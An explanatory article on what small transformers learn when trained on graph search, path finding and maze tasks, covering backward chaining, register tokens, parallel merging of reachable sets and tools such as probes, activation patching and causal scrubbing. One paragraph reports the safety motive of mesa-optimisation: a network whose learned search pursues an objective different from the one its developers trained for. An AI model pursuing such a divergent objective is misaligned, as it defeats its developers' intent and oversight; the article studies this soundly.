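# Transformers trained on graph search and planning tasks: the algorithms they learn and what these show about large language models

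## The tasks, the networks and how a learned algorithm is identified

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes a sequence of text units and predicts the next one. Researchers also train much smaller transformers from scratch on a single problem: finding a route between two points in a network, solving a maze, hitting a target number in an arithmetic puzzle, or reproducing the steps of a textbook search algorithm. They then examine the trained model to find out what it computes. Related work does the same with neural networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These networks are recurrent, meaning that they repeatedly update an internal state. In that work, planning means choosing actions based on the predicted consequences of whole sequences of actions.

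Large language models solve many reasoning problems, but benchmark scores measure only their answers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that such scores don't show whether a model reasons or matches memorised patterns. Researchers can check this in a small network trained on one well-understood task by examining its internal workings.

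### Graphs and search

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with connections (edges) between some of them. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way. For example, a directed graph might have the edges A→B, B→D, D→E, A→C, C→F and F→G. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, so A→C→F→G is a path of three edges. A node is reachable from another if a path leads to it from that node. In this graph, only F and G are reachable from C, and only D and E are reachable from B.

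This graph is also a tree. One node, the root A, has no incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one, so a single path leads from the root to each other node. The nodes without outgoing edges, E and G, are its leaves.

Path finding means naming a path from a given start to a given goal. In going from A to G, only the first move is difficult, because it is the only one that requires a choice. One cannot tell from the edges A→B and A→C alone which is right, so one has to follow both branches for three steps, until the branch through C reaches G. This number of steps is called the lookahead.

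Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. In the usual rule, given in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), the search moves to an unvisited child of the current node and marks it as visited. If no unvisited child remains, it returns to the parent and tries another branch. In the example, if the search tries B first, it visits A, B, D and E, goes back through D and B to A, then visits C, F and G. The marks keep the search from repeating a loop endlessly when the graph contains one.

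Breadth-first search instead visits all nodes one edge from the start, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. Here it visits B and C, then D and F, then E and G. Because it visits nearer nodes first, it finds a shortest path. If the graph also had an edge E→G, depth-first search would return A→B→D→E→G, which has four edges, while breadth-first search would reach G through F in three.

A* search uses an estimate of the remaining distance. Among the nodes found so far it always expands the one with the smallest value of

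$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of getting from the start to node $n$ and $h(n)$ is the estimated cost from $n$ to the goal. In a maze on a grid, $h$ can be the number of squares to the goal with the walls ignored. If the estimate is never too high, A* still finds a shortest path, usually after expanding fewer nodes than breadth-first search.

All of these procedures can also run backward from the goal. In the original tree, going backward from G leads to F, then C, then A, with only one incoming edge to follow at each step. This is called backward chaining, and it takes three look-ups, whereas forward search may visit all six other nodes. With at most one path between two nodes, trees require little real search, so Ma and Sojoudi regard them as a weak test. Adding the edge E→G removes part of the advantage of going backward, because G then has two possible predecessors.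 General directed graphs can also have loops and dead ends, so a correct procedure has to keep track of where it has been.

### What fits into one forward pass

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which in these tasks are usually single symbols such as a node's name. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

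$$x_{\ell,i} = x_{\ell-1,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell,i} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell,i}.$$

The running vector $x$ at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it, so later layers can read what an early layer wrote unless a layer in between overwrites it.

The term $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell,i}$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the residual stream at $i$. The weight on position $j$ is

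$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

with $d$ the length of the key vectors. A head can thus perform a look-up, for instance "find the edge that ends in G and bring back where it starts". The term $\mathrm{MLP}_{\ell,i}$ comes from a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into one score per possible token, a logit, and the logits into probabilities. One such run from input to next-token prediction is a forward pass. To write a longer text, the program appends the chosen token and runs the network again.

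The number of layers limits search because some look-ups depend on the results of others. To chain backward from G, the network must find the edge that ends in G, which gives F, and then the edge that ends in F. It can't form the second query until the first answer is in the residual stream. All heads in a layer read the same input in parallel, so the second look-up must happen in a later layer. A network with $L$ layers can therefore chain at most $L$ such look-ups, and it often uses the first layer to join the two ends of each listed edge. Consistent with this, Brinkmann and colleagues found that their tree-solving network could climb at most $L-1$ edges from the goal by backward chaining.

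That limit on dependent steps does not by itself determine how many edges of the graph a network can cover, because one step may join two stretches of path that earlier layers worked out in parallel. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every $k \geq 3$ a transformer with $k$ layers can carry out a form of depth-first search with a look-ahead of $1+2^{k-3}$ edges, which is 2 edges with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

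Writing intermediate steps relaxes the limit further because each new token adds another forward pass. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough when the network writes out each move of a depth-first search. A single layer can in principle also pick the next child, but on dense graphs of $N$ nodes its size (heads times vector width times numerical precision) must grow with $N^2$, compared with roughly $N \log N$ for two layers.

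### How researchers set up the tasks

The graph can be given in the prompt or stored in the network's weights. In the first design, each example lists the edges of a new graph, usually in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the start, so the network has to compute its answer from a graph it has not seen before. In the second, all training examples use one fixed graph, and the prompt names only the start and the goal. The network must store the edges in its parameters, but it can also store answers, such as which nodes can reach which, so success is weaker evidence of search.

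The other difference is whether the search happens inside a forward pass or in written tokens. In internal search, no intermediate steps appear in the output. The network may still print the solution path node by node, but it must find the right first move from A before writing anything. In written search, the tokens spell out the exploration, including failed branches and returns. For the example above, the search trace would be A B D E D B A C F G, whereas the solution path is A C F G. Such a trace can be training data or the output of a trained model. Researchers can read it directly, but they have to infer internal search from the network's activations, the numbers it computes during the forward pass.

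The correct algorithm for tasks like these is known, so researchers can work out in advance what each intermediate result should be and look for it. A short program can also generate as many examples as they need. Memorisation is easy to rule out when the graph is in the prompt. Sixteen distinct labels can be assigned to a single tree shape in up to 16! (about 21 trillion) ways, so a network trained on a few hundred thousand trees cannot have memorised those in the test set.

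Ruling out memorisation does not show that a network searches, because the network may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples without searching. tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to find shortest paths through grid mazes. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, they warn that sophisticated search can be hard to tell from crude rules that happen to suffice, and they treat the two as ends of a continuum. They propose testing the networks on mazes of other sizes, mazes generated by other methods, and mazes with several valid routes where the training mazes had only one. A search procedure should lose less accuracy on these mazes than a rule fitted to the training mazes.

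Their reason for the project was AI safety. Mesa-optimisation is the possibility that training produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that this objective differs from the one the developers trained for. One member of the project gives the example of a network trained on mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner. The network might learn to head for that corner and fail once the exit moved. Some accounts of how advanced AI could become dangerous assume this kind of learned search, so the group wanted to know what it looks like inside a network. They used mazes because networks trained on them required fewer resources and were easier to study than a pretrained language model. Researchers who later studied search in small transformers had other motives too, including curiosity about what the architecture can compute.

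### Probes, patching and causal scrubbing

Correct answers are not enough to identify the algorithm a network has learned. On a tree, for example, forward and backward search return the same path. Researchers therefore test claims about the network's activations, using three main tools.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from activations, for example which node is the goal's parent from the residual stream at the last position. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes $\hat{y} = g(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are fitted on labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into class probabilities. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, notes that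 activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Low accuracy is inconclusive as well, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot extract.

A probe that is too powerful may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network's representations. This is a particular risk in graph tasks, because the prompt determines the whole path and a strong enough classifier could solve the graph from the raw edge list. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping the probe simple, comparing it with one trained on random labels, and running it on representations from an untrained network. If the probe does as well on the untrained network, its success is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

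Activation patching tests for use. The researcher takes two inputs with different correct answers, say the example tree with goal G (first move C) and with goal E (first move B). She runs the network on the first and stores its activations, then runs it on the second while replacing one component's activation, such as one head's output, with the stored one. The measure is the difference in logits,

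$$LD = \mathrm{Logit}(C) - \mathrm{Logit}(B).$$

Without the replacement this should be negative. If it moves towards C, the output depends on what that component carries, which could be the goal's name, the goal's parent or the finished answer. All three differ between the two inputs, so only further pairs of inputs can separate them. A null result is also inconclusive, because another part of the network may carry the same information and make up for the change. Explanations built from such interventions are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

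*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a method for testing a whole hypothesis about exactly which part of a network represents which quantity. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head's output at the last position represents the node two edges above the goal. Then replacing that output with the same head's output on any other tree where that node is the same should preserve performance, however much the rest of the tree differs. The full procedure works back from the network's output and makes every replacement the hypothesis permits in the same run. Parts that the hypothesis does not mention receive activations from random inputs. The method uses real activations because setting a component to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the drop in performance is then weak evidence of what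 the component does.

The result is the share of performance that survives. In the version that Brinkmann and colleagues use,

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}},$$

where each $L$ is a loss, a measure of prediction error: that of the network after the replacements, that of a model which gives every token the same score, and that of the intact network. If guessing evenly among 16 nodes gives a loss of 2.77, the intact network 0.02 and the scrubbed one 0.16, the hypothesis recovers about 95%. Redwood Research took a different zero point, the loss after shuffling the correct labels. A confident network does much worse on shuffled labels than an even guess would, so the same scrubbed loss earns a higher percentage there, and figures from the two versions are not comparable.

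Redwood Research's own trials show how demanding the test is. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84%, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In a two-layer language model, the simple version of that account recovered 35%, and a version with several additions recovered 86%.

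A false hypothesis can still score highly. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports tests on artificial computations whose true workings were known. One computation compared two positive digits by checking whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that it checked $x_0 > x_1$ got a perfect score, because the two checks always agree for positive digits. Similarly, in graph search, a claim such as "these layers output the right next node" would pass for any working algorithm. To support backward chaining in particular, a hypothesis has to name the intermediate node expected at each layer. The post also reports false hypotheses that passed because the replacements improved some predictions and worsened others, leaving the average unchanged. Redwood Research adds that the method cannot separate two quantities that always occur together in the data.

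Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that it had mainly produced negative results about interpretability, and that he knew of no very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy size. His group gave up interpretability work a few months after the study. Someone replying to him pointed out that the method had given better results on very small networks, and that the explanation of one trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

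## Backward chaining in a tree, one layer at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network to write the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree has 16 nodes and is binary, so no node has more than two outgoing edges. The prompt lists the 15 edges in shuffled order and then names the goal and the root. For the six-edge tree used as an example above, a prompt could read

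D→E, A→C, F→G, B→D, A→B, C→F | G : A

and the correct continuation would be C F G. In the real prompts the nodes are numbers from 0 to 15. Each edge takes up three tokens (its source, its target and the punctuation mark after it), and every node has one token for its role as a source and another for its role as a target.

The network has six layers with one attention head each, vectors of length 128 and 1.2 million parameters. Training on 150,000 trees took less than a day on a single graphics card. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the trained network, always choosing the most probable next token, wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

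### Climbing from the goal

The first layer prepares the look-ups. At each edge's target, the head attends to the token just before it, which is the edge's source, and adds that source to the residual stream. After layer 1, the position of F in C→F holds both C and F. At the last position in the prompt, where the network predicts the next node, the same head attends to the goal instead. In the example, this position then holds the current node A and the goal G.

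From layer 2 onward the heads act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer brought to the last position, finds the edge that ends in it, and copies that edge's source:

$$[A][B]\ldots[B] \rightarrow [A].$$

It works like an induction head in reverse. In the terms of attention, the query is the node B, the matching key is the target token B in the edge list, and the value is the source A, which layer 1 wrote at that same position. In the example tree this gives:

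| Layer | Edge found | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | G (copied from the prompt) |
| 2 | F→G | F |
| 3 | C→F | C |
| 4 | A→C | A |

The chain has now reached the current node. The node added just before that, C, is the correct first move, and layers 5 and 6 have no edges left to climb. The network outputs C and runs again with C as the current node. The chain from G now climbs only two edges, through F to C, so the next move is F. The network repeats the climb from the goal for every node it outputs, and the climb gets shorter each time. The six layers contain five deduction heads, so the method works for goals up to five edges away.

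### Testing the deduction heads

Brinkmann and colleagues first checked layer 1 with linear probes, which they trained on 8,000 examples and tested on another 8,000. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe for the whole edge at the target's position scored 0.11 on the raw input and 1.00 after layer 1. At the source's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the source comes before the target and attention can't reach later tokens. The score of a probe for the goal at the current position rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The low scores on the raw input show that the probe was too weak to assemble the edge by itself.

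For layer 2, multiplying out the network's weights shows which tokens the head would match. The attention score is highest where the goal and the listed target are the same node. This calculation is intractable for later layers because the feed-forward networks in between transform what one head passes to the next.

The evidence for the later layers therefore comes from causal scrubbing. To test the hypothesis that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped each head's output between pairs of trees that share this node. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. They swapped one head at a time, a milder test than the full scrubbing procedure.

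On longer paths, swapping outputs still worked as expected in the first four layers, but in layers 5 and 6 it made the network confidently predict wrong nodes. The heads in these two layers climb the tree when the goal is near but do something else when it is far away.

### Paths of more than five edges

One of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues print as an example has node 9 as its root and node 11 as the goal. Two branches leave the root:

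9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11

9→7→8→14→4→3→2

Only the root has two children, so the network has to choose only once, between 1 and 7. The goal, 11, is nine edges from the root. Five deduction heads starting from 11 would reach 10, 12, 6, 0 and 15, and stop four edges short of the root.

The network covers the rest of the path by climbing from other nodes at the same time. It does so at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens: positions whose own content the network no longer needs. Some of these are punctuation marks. Others are source tokens, which have become redundant because layer 1 has already copied them to the targets. In layer 1 a register token takes up some node of the tree as a subgoal, and the deduction heads then climb from that node just as they climb from the real goal. Suppose that one register token starts from 6 and another, the bar at the end of the edge list, from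 13:

| Layer | Last position | First register token | Second register token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

After layer 4 the last position has climbed from 11 to 6. The first register token holds the stretch from 6 to 13, so in layer 5 the last position can copy it and climb three edges at once. In layer 6 it can do the same with the stretch from 13 to 9. This completes the chain from the goal to the root, which includes node 1 but not node 7. With the starting nodes in this illustration the stretches meet exactly, but in the network they may overlap or leave gaps.

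Brinkmann and colleagues examined the subgoals that register tokens use in 1,000 trees and found that each position tends to use a particular node. The token at position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6. It starts from another node if 6 has not yet appeared as a source in the edge list, or if 6 is a leaf and so never appears as one. The weights of the first head partly explain this, because the query at each position matches the keys of particular node numbers. The goal comes after the edge list in the prompt, and a position cannot attend to later tokens, so the chains at these positions cannot depend on the goal. The network computes them for every tree, and many must go unused.

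To check that the register tokens hold such stretches, the researchers used the attention patterns to work out which nodes each token should have collected, then trained a probe to predict that stretch from the activations after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82%. Because its labels came from the network's own attention, this confirms that each token stores what its head attended to, but doesn't independently check that the path found is the useful one.

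Patching tests whether the output depends on the stretches stored in the register tokens. At nodes where the network had to choose between children, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree, in ten runs of 1,000 samples. The replacement had no effect on the difference in logits when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a large effect beyond five. We would expect this if the network needs register tokens only when the goal is too far away for direct climbing. On long paths, though, the replacement did not account for the whole prediction, so the network must have another source of information.

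### The rule against leaves

The other source is a heuristic in the last two layers, 5 and 6, which raises the logits of the current node's children unless they are leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues call it a one-step lookahead, but it involves no search along a path. The heads in these layers attend to every edge in the list except those that start at the current node. They lower the logit of each attended edge's target, raise the logit of its source, and lower the logits of nodes already on the path.

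In the example tree with A as the current node, the heads skip A→B and A→C and attend to the other four edges. B and C each gain score as the source of an edge. D and F gain score once as a source and lose it once as a target, which roughly cancels out. E and G only lose score, and A loses score because it is already on the path. B and C therefore have the highest scores. If C had no children, it would gain nothing, and B would score highest.

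The rule is useful because a leaf can be the right next node only if it is the goal, and direct climbing already finds a goal one edge away. It also suits long paths. A path of 12 edges takes up 13 of the 16 nodes, so only three remain for side branches, and many of those branches are single leaves. The rule does not help choose between nodes 1 and 7 in the nine-edge example, since both have children.

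Linear probes for this information found almost nothing before the last two layers. The F1 score for identifying the current node's children was 0.00% after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The score for identifying which children are leaves rose from 49.71% after layer 5 to 95.76% after layer 6. Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing test, but left alone whatever the last two heads read from the target positions and the register tokens. The network then kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths, which shows that the missing information is in those positions. The result supports the details of merging less strongly, because a hypothesis has fewer ways to fail when less of the network is replaced.

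### How far the account reaches

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the original code and found three things to change. First, the code scored correct tokens, whereas the published description refers to complete paths, and a network that gets 99.7% of tokens right would get fewer whole paths right. Second, Brinkmann and colleagues describe the trees as a uniform random sample, but the code first laid out a path of set length and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. A child whose parent was off the path therefore always had a higher number than that parent, so any edge from a higher number to a lower one had to start on the path. A network could exploit this without searching. Third, Maltoni and Ferrara dropped the separate tokens for sources and targets, because a node's place in the pair already shows its role.

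After these changes, a network of the same size, trained for about 50 passes through 150,000 trees, wrote 99.9% of paths completely correctly. So the high accuracy did not depend on the flawed generator or on the double set of tokens, which Brinkmann and colleagues had listed as a limitation. Maltoni and Ferrara say their experiments confirmed the earlier findings about the mechanism, but note that nobody has yet identified the exact circuit that merges the stretches from the register tokens.

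Their training records suggest how a network can arrive at such a procedure. After the first pass through the data, the network predicted the last nodes of a path much better than the first ones, and it solved short paths before long ones. The last nodes are close to the goal and need only one or two look-ups, so the network can learn them first and then extend the same operation through more layers. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained it only to give a yes-or-no answer (can the root reach this leaf?), it had no easier nodes to learn first, and its accuracy stayed at 50–60%. With the flawed generator, it had reached 80–90% on the same question.

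The order of the edges is a more serious restriction. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled lists but analysed only lists in backward order, which begin with the edges at the leaves and end with those at the root. Few shuffled lists have this order. It matters because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. In a backward list, the edges closer to the root come later, so only tokens near the end of the list can climb far up the tree. In a list that starts at the root, every target position could run its own chain, which would be close to how other transformers merge reachable sets at every node. Preliminary checks by Brinkmann and colleagues suggested that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

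They conclude that the network learned an algorithm that goes beyond memorised patterns, but say that this does not show a general ability to reason. They leave open whether language models trained on natural text use anything similar. They also suggest that transformers may have a bias towards highly parallel strategies in search and planning, but one network with a single head per layer is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

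### Writing the path backward first

The network needs its depth because it has to write the path from root to leaf, which is the harder direction. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a network with two layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward part on the same trees. It reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the data when writing from leaf to root, but only 54% after 50 passes when writing from root to leaf. From leaf to root, each new node is the parent of the previous one, so each forward pass needs only one look-up.

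Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that under simplified conditions a single layer is enough, and that training finds suitable weights. Their network receives each edge as one column that already joins the parent's vector $x$ to the child's vector $y$, which spares it the work that layer 1 does in the six-layer network. To write the path from the goal to the root it uses one attention head:

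$$\hat{o} = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Y^\top B\, x_{\mathrm{last}}\right).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ hold the parents and children from all columns, $x_{\mathrm{last}}$ is the current node, and $B$ is the matrix that training adjusts. The head compares the current node with every child and returns the edge where they match. The program appends that edge to the input, and the edge's parent becomes the next current node.

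The construction needs a $B$ for which the score is $\alpha$ when the two nodes are the same and 0 when they differ. With $n$ columns, of which one matches, the correct edge gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + n - 1}.$$

In the seven-node example, the first step has eight columns (six for the edges, one for the root and one for the goal), so $\alpha = 10$ gives the correct edge more than 99.9% of the weight. The output approaches the exact answer as $\alpha$ grows. Yang and colleagues show that gradient descent, starting from $B = 0$, steadily raises the scores for matching nodes while the other scores stay small.

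For the path from root to goal, the network first writes the reverse path and then turns it around. This takes two heads and a marker that tells which stage the network is in. For the path A→C→F→G the output consists of six pairs:

(G,F), (F,C), (C,A), (A,C), (C,F), (F,G)

In the first three steps, the marker for the backward stage makes head 1 look up the current node in the edge list. Head 2 compares the current node with the root, which has its own column in the prompt, and switches the marker when the two match. After the switch, head 1 finds the pair from the backward stage that ends in the current node and swaps its two members. At C, for example, (F,C) becomes (C,F), which leads to F.

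The proof assumes that the vectors for different nodes are orthogonal, that training uses the squared error, and that all training trees are perfect binary trees, in which every node above the leaves has two children and all leaves are at the same depth. The number of training steps needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$ for the backward path and as $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$ for the two-stage task. The trained network also works on trees of other shapes and path lengths. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had zero to three children, and the test error went to zero for both tasks. The nodes must come from the same pool as in training, because $B$ has to learn a match for each of them.

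Yang and colleagues trained their network to carry out a prescribed method, with target outputs that contain the reverse path and the moment of the switch. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues saw only paths from root to goal and learned to climb from the goal without any example. Because Yang and colleagues' network writes out its steps, it has no limit of $L-1$ edges and needs no register tokens. It solves the nine-edge tree with a single layer by writing 18 pairs, while Brinkmann and colleagues' six-layer network writes only the nine nodes of the path after the root.

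## Merging reachable sets at every node in parallel

The six-layer network of Brinkmann and colleagues merges stretches of path only at its register tokens, and only the longer paths depend on those tokens. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained networks that appear to search mainly by merging, which takes place at every node's position at once. Each network was given a directed acyclic graph (a directed graph without loops), a start node and a goal reachable from it, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. It wrote only that one node, so the whole search had to fit into a single forward pass. Nodes in these graphs, unlike those in a tree, can have several incoming edges.

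The prompt lists the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, and finally the current node, which is the start again. The main network had six layers with one attention head each and took up to 128 tokens as input, enough for graphs of 41 nodes. It had no causal mask (the restriction to earlier tokens), so every position could attend to every other. A program generated new examples throughout training, 883 million in all, and removed any that appeared in the test set. When a graph had several paths to the goal, Saparov and colleagues counted any next node on one of them as correct.

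### Lookahead as a measure of difficulty

Saparov and colleagues grade each graph by its lookahead $L$, not by the length of the path:

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

$P$ is the path from the start to the goal, the $S_i$ are the paths from the start that share no other node with $P$, and $|\cdot|$ is the number of edges in a path. The formula reflects the two ways a forward search can determine the answer. The search either reaches the goal, which takes $|P|$ steps, or exhausts every wrong branch, which takes as many steps as the longest one has edges.

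In the tree with the branches A→B→D→E and A→C→F→G, both numbers are 3 when the goal is G. When the goal is F, the lookahead is 2. If B had no outgoing edges, the lookahead would be 1 however far away the goal was, because one step would rule B out. The sixteen-node tree with the nine-edge path has a lookahead of 6 because its wrong branch ends after six edges.

### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues trained the same network on three distributions of graphs. For the one they call naive, a program puts the nodes in a line and gives each node one to four parents from those to its left, most often one. It then picks a start and a goal at random. Most of these graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and larger lookaheads are exponentially rarer.

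In a star graph, several chains of equal length lead away from the start node at the centre, and the goal is at the end of one chain. Bachmann and Nagarajan used this shape in earlier work on how spurious correlations mislead transformers.

The balanced distribution makes long searches as common as short ones and removes clues that would let a network find the answer without searching. The program lays out a chain of $L$ edges from the start to the goal, then attaches more branches of $L$ or $L+1$ edges to the start so that no wrong branch ends early. A network could still exploit the fact that only the start has no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. The program therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, and more nodes with up to three parents and three children each.

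The table shows each network's accuracy on new graphs, in per cent. Columns headed by a number show results for balanced graphs with that lookahead.

| Trained on | Naive | Star | 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
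| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs gets 99% of naive test graphs right but fails as soon as it has to look five steps ahead. Its apparent improvement at larger lookaheads probably comes from guessing. With a lookahead of 20, a graph of 41 nodes has room for only one wrong branch, so a guess is right half the time, whereas graphs with a lookahead of 5 can have several wrong branches. A high score on graphs drawn from the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a network searches if those graphs rarely require search. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that what a simplified transformer learns depends on its training graphs in a similar way.

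The network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 generalized only slightly beyond that range. Its accuracy was 99% at a lookahead of 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15 and to about half from 17 onward, although the same architecture can handle a lookahead of 20.

Saparov and colleagues also repeated the training with each edge written as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the network had to name the next step in a proof. Training went much the same way, which suggests that the results don't depend on the symbolic notation.

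### Doubling the reach in each layer

The algorithm that Saparov and colleagues propose keeps a set of nodes at each node's position, namely those known to be reachable from it. In every layer, each position looks for a node at the edge of its own set, copies that node's set and forms the union of the two. If $R_\ell(v)$ is the set at node $v$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$R_{\ell+1}(v) = R_\ell(v) \cup R_\ell(u), \qquad u \in R_\ell(v).$$

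Take a chain of eight edges, 0→1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8. Layer 1 joins the two ends of each edge, after which the sets grow as follows:

| After layer | Set at node 0 | Set at node 2 | Set at node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 8 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 8 |

By layer 4, the last node in node 0's reachable set is node 4, so the layer adds node 4's set to node 0's and extends it by four edges. Four layers are therefore enough to establish that node 8 is reachable from node 0. A network that follows one edge per layer would need nine, counting the first layer. For 32 edges, merging takes 6 layers and following one edge per layer takes 33.

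At a fork, the right next node is the child whose set contains the goal. The search can also run backward, with each position storing the nodes that can reach it. The right next node is then the start node's child that appears in the goal's set.

This faster method needs more room in the vectors, because each position has to hold a whole set of nodes, whereas a deduction head retrieves only one node at a time. The sets also don't record distances. Ma and Sojoudi construct a depth-first search whose reach similarly doubles with each added layer, and they point out that testing only whether a node is reachable does not identify the shortest path. Nor does such a test by itself make the search exponentially more efficient in the worst case.

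### The number of layers that connectivity requires

The doubling agrees with earlier theory. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares a transformer with a group of computers, each with too little memory for the whole problem. The computers work in rounds and exchange messages after each one. An attention layer can do roughly the work of one round, and a few rounds can do the work of a layer. Known methods for such computers find the connected parts of a graph in a number of rounds proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ bounds the distance between any two connected nodes. A transformer can therefore find them with on the order of $\log D$ layers, even if its vectors are much shorter than its input.

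Sanford and colleagues also argue that substantially fewer layers would not be enough. Their argument assumes a widely used but unproven conjecture that such computers need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$ nodes. It applies only to narrow networks, because a network whose vectors were as long as its input could collect the whole graph at one position and solve the task there.

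These theorems concern connected parts of a graph, ignoring edge direction. For directed graphs, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) describes a transformer that decides whether one node can reach another in any graph of $n$ nodes, using $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers and padding the input to more than $n^3$ tokens. For 41 nodes, that is 30 layers and more than 68,000 tokens. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained handles nearly all of its 41-node graphs with six layers and 128 tokens. The construction is guaranteed to work on every graph, unlike the trained network, but it clearly uses far more layers and tokens than a network needs in practice.

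Training can find a doubling procedure too, at least on a simpler task. Sanford and colleagues trained networks to follow a series of $k$ hops through a string of letters. In the string baebcabebdea, one hop from the final a leads to b, the letter after the previous a. A second hop from that b leads to c, the letter after the previous b. They prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, and the trained networks matched this closely. Networks with four layers performed well up to 4 hops, with five up to 8, and with six up to 16.

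The attention patterns in these networks corresponded to intermediate hops, as in the construction in the proof. The networks had a causal mask, so doubling doesn't require positions to attend to later tokens. However, each hop in this task has only one possible continuation, so the networks never had to choose between branches.

### Rebuilding the computation from the attention weights

To find out whether their networks merge sets, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each input. They began with the attention weights of the last position in the last layer. They set each weight to zero and, in a second test, to a large value, and marked it as important if either change lowered the logit of the predicted node by more than 0.4. The second test was needed because some heads attend strongly to every token except one, and the low weight on that token carries the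 information. They marked a weight in an earlier layer if changing it affected either the prediction or the important weights in the last layer.

To determine what each important weight depends on, they then replaced one node number in the prompt with an unused number, or erased the code for one position. They held the earlier attention patterns fixed and measured how much the match between query and key changed. If replacing node 7 weakens the match, for example, the head must be using information about node 7.

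In the last step they combined these pieces, starting at the first layer, where each position contains only its own token and place in the sequence. They counted an attention operation as explained if its two positions already contained all the information the match depended on. The receiving position then also contained that information in the next layer. They removed operations with no path to the prediction, and the rest formed a graph of the computation for that one input.

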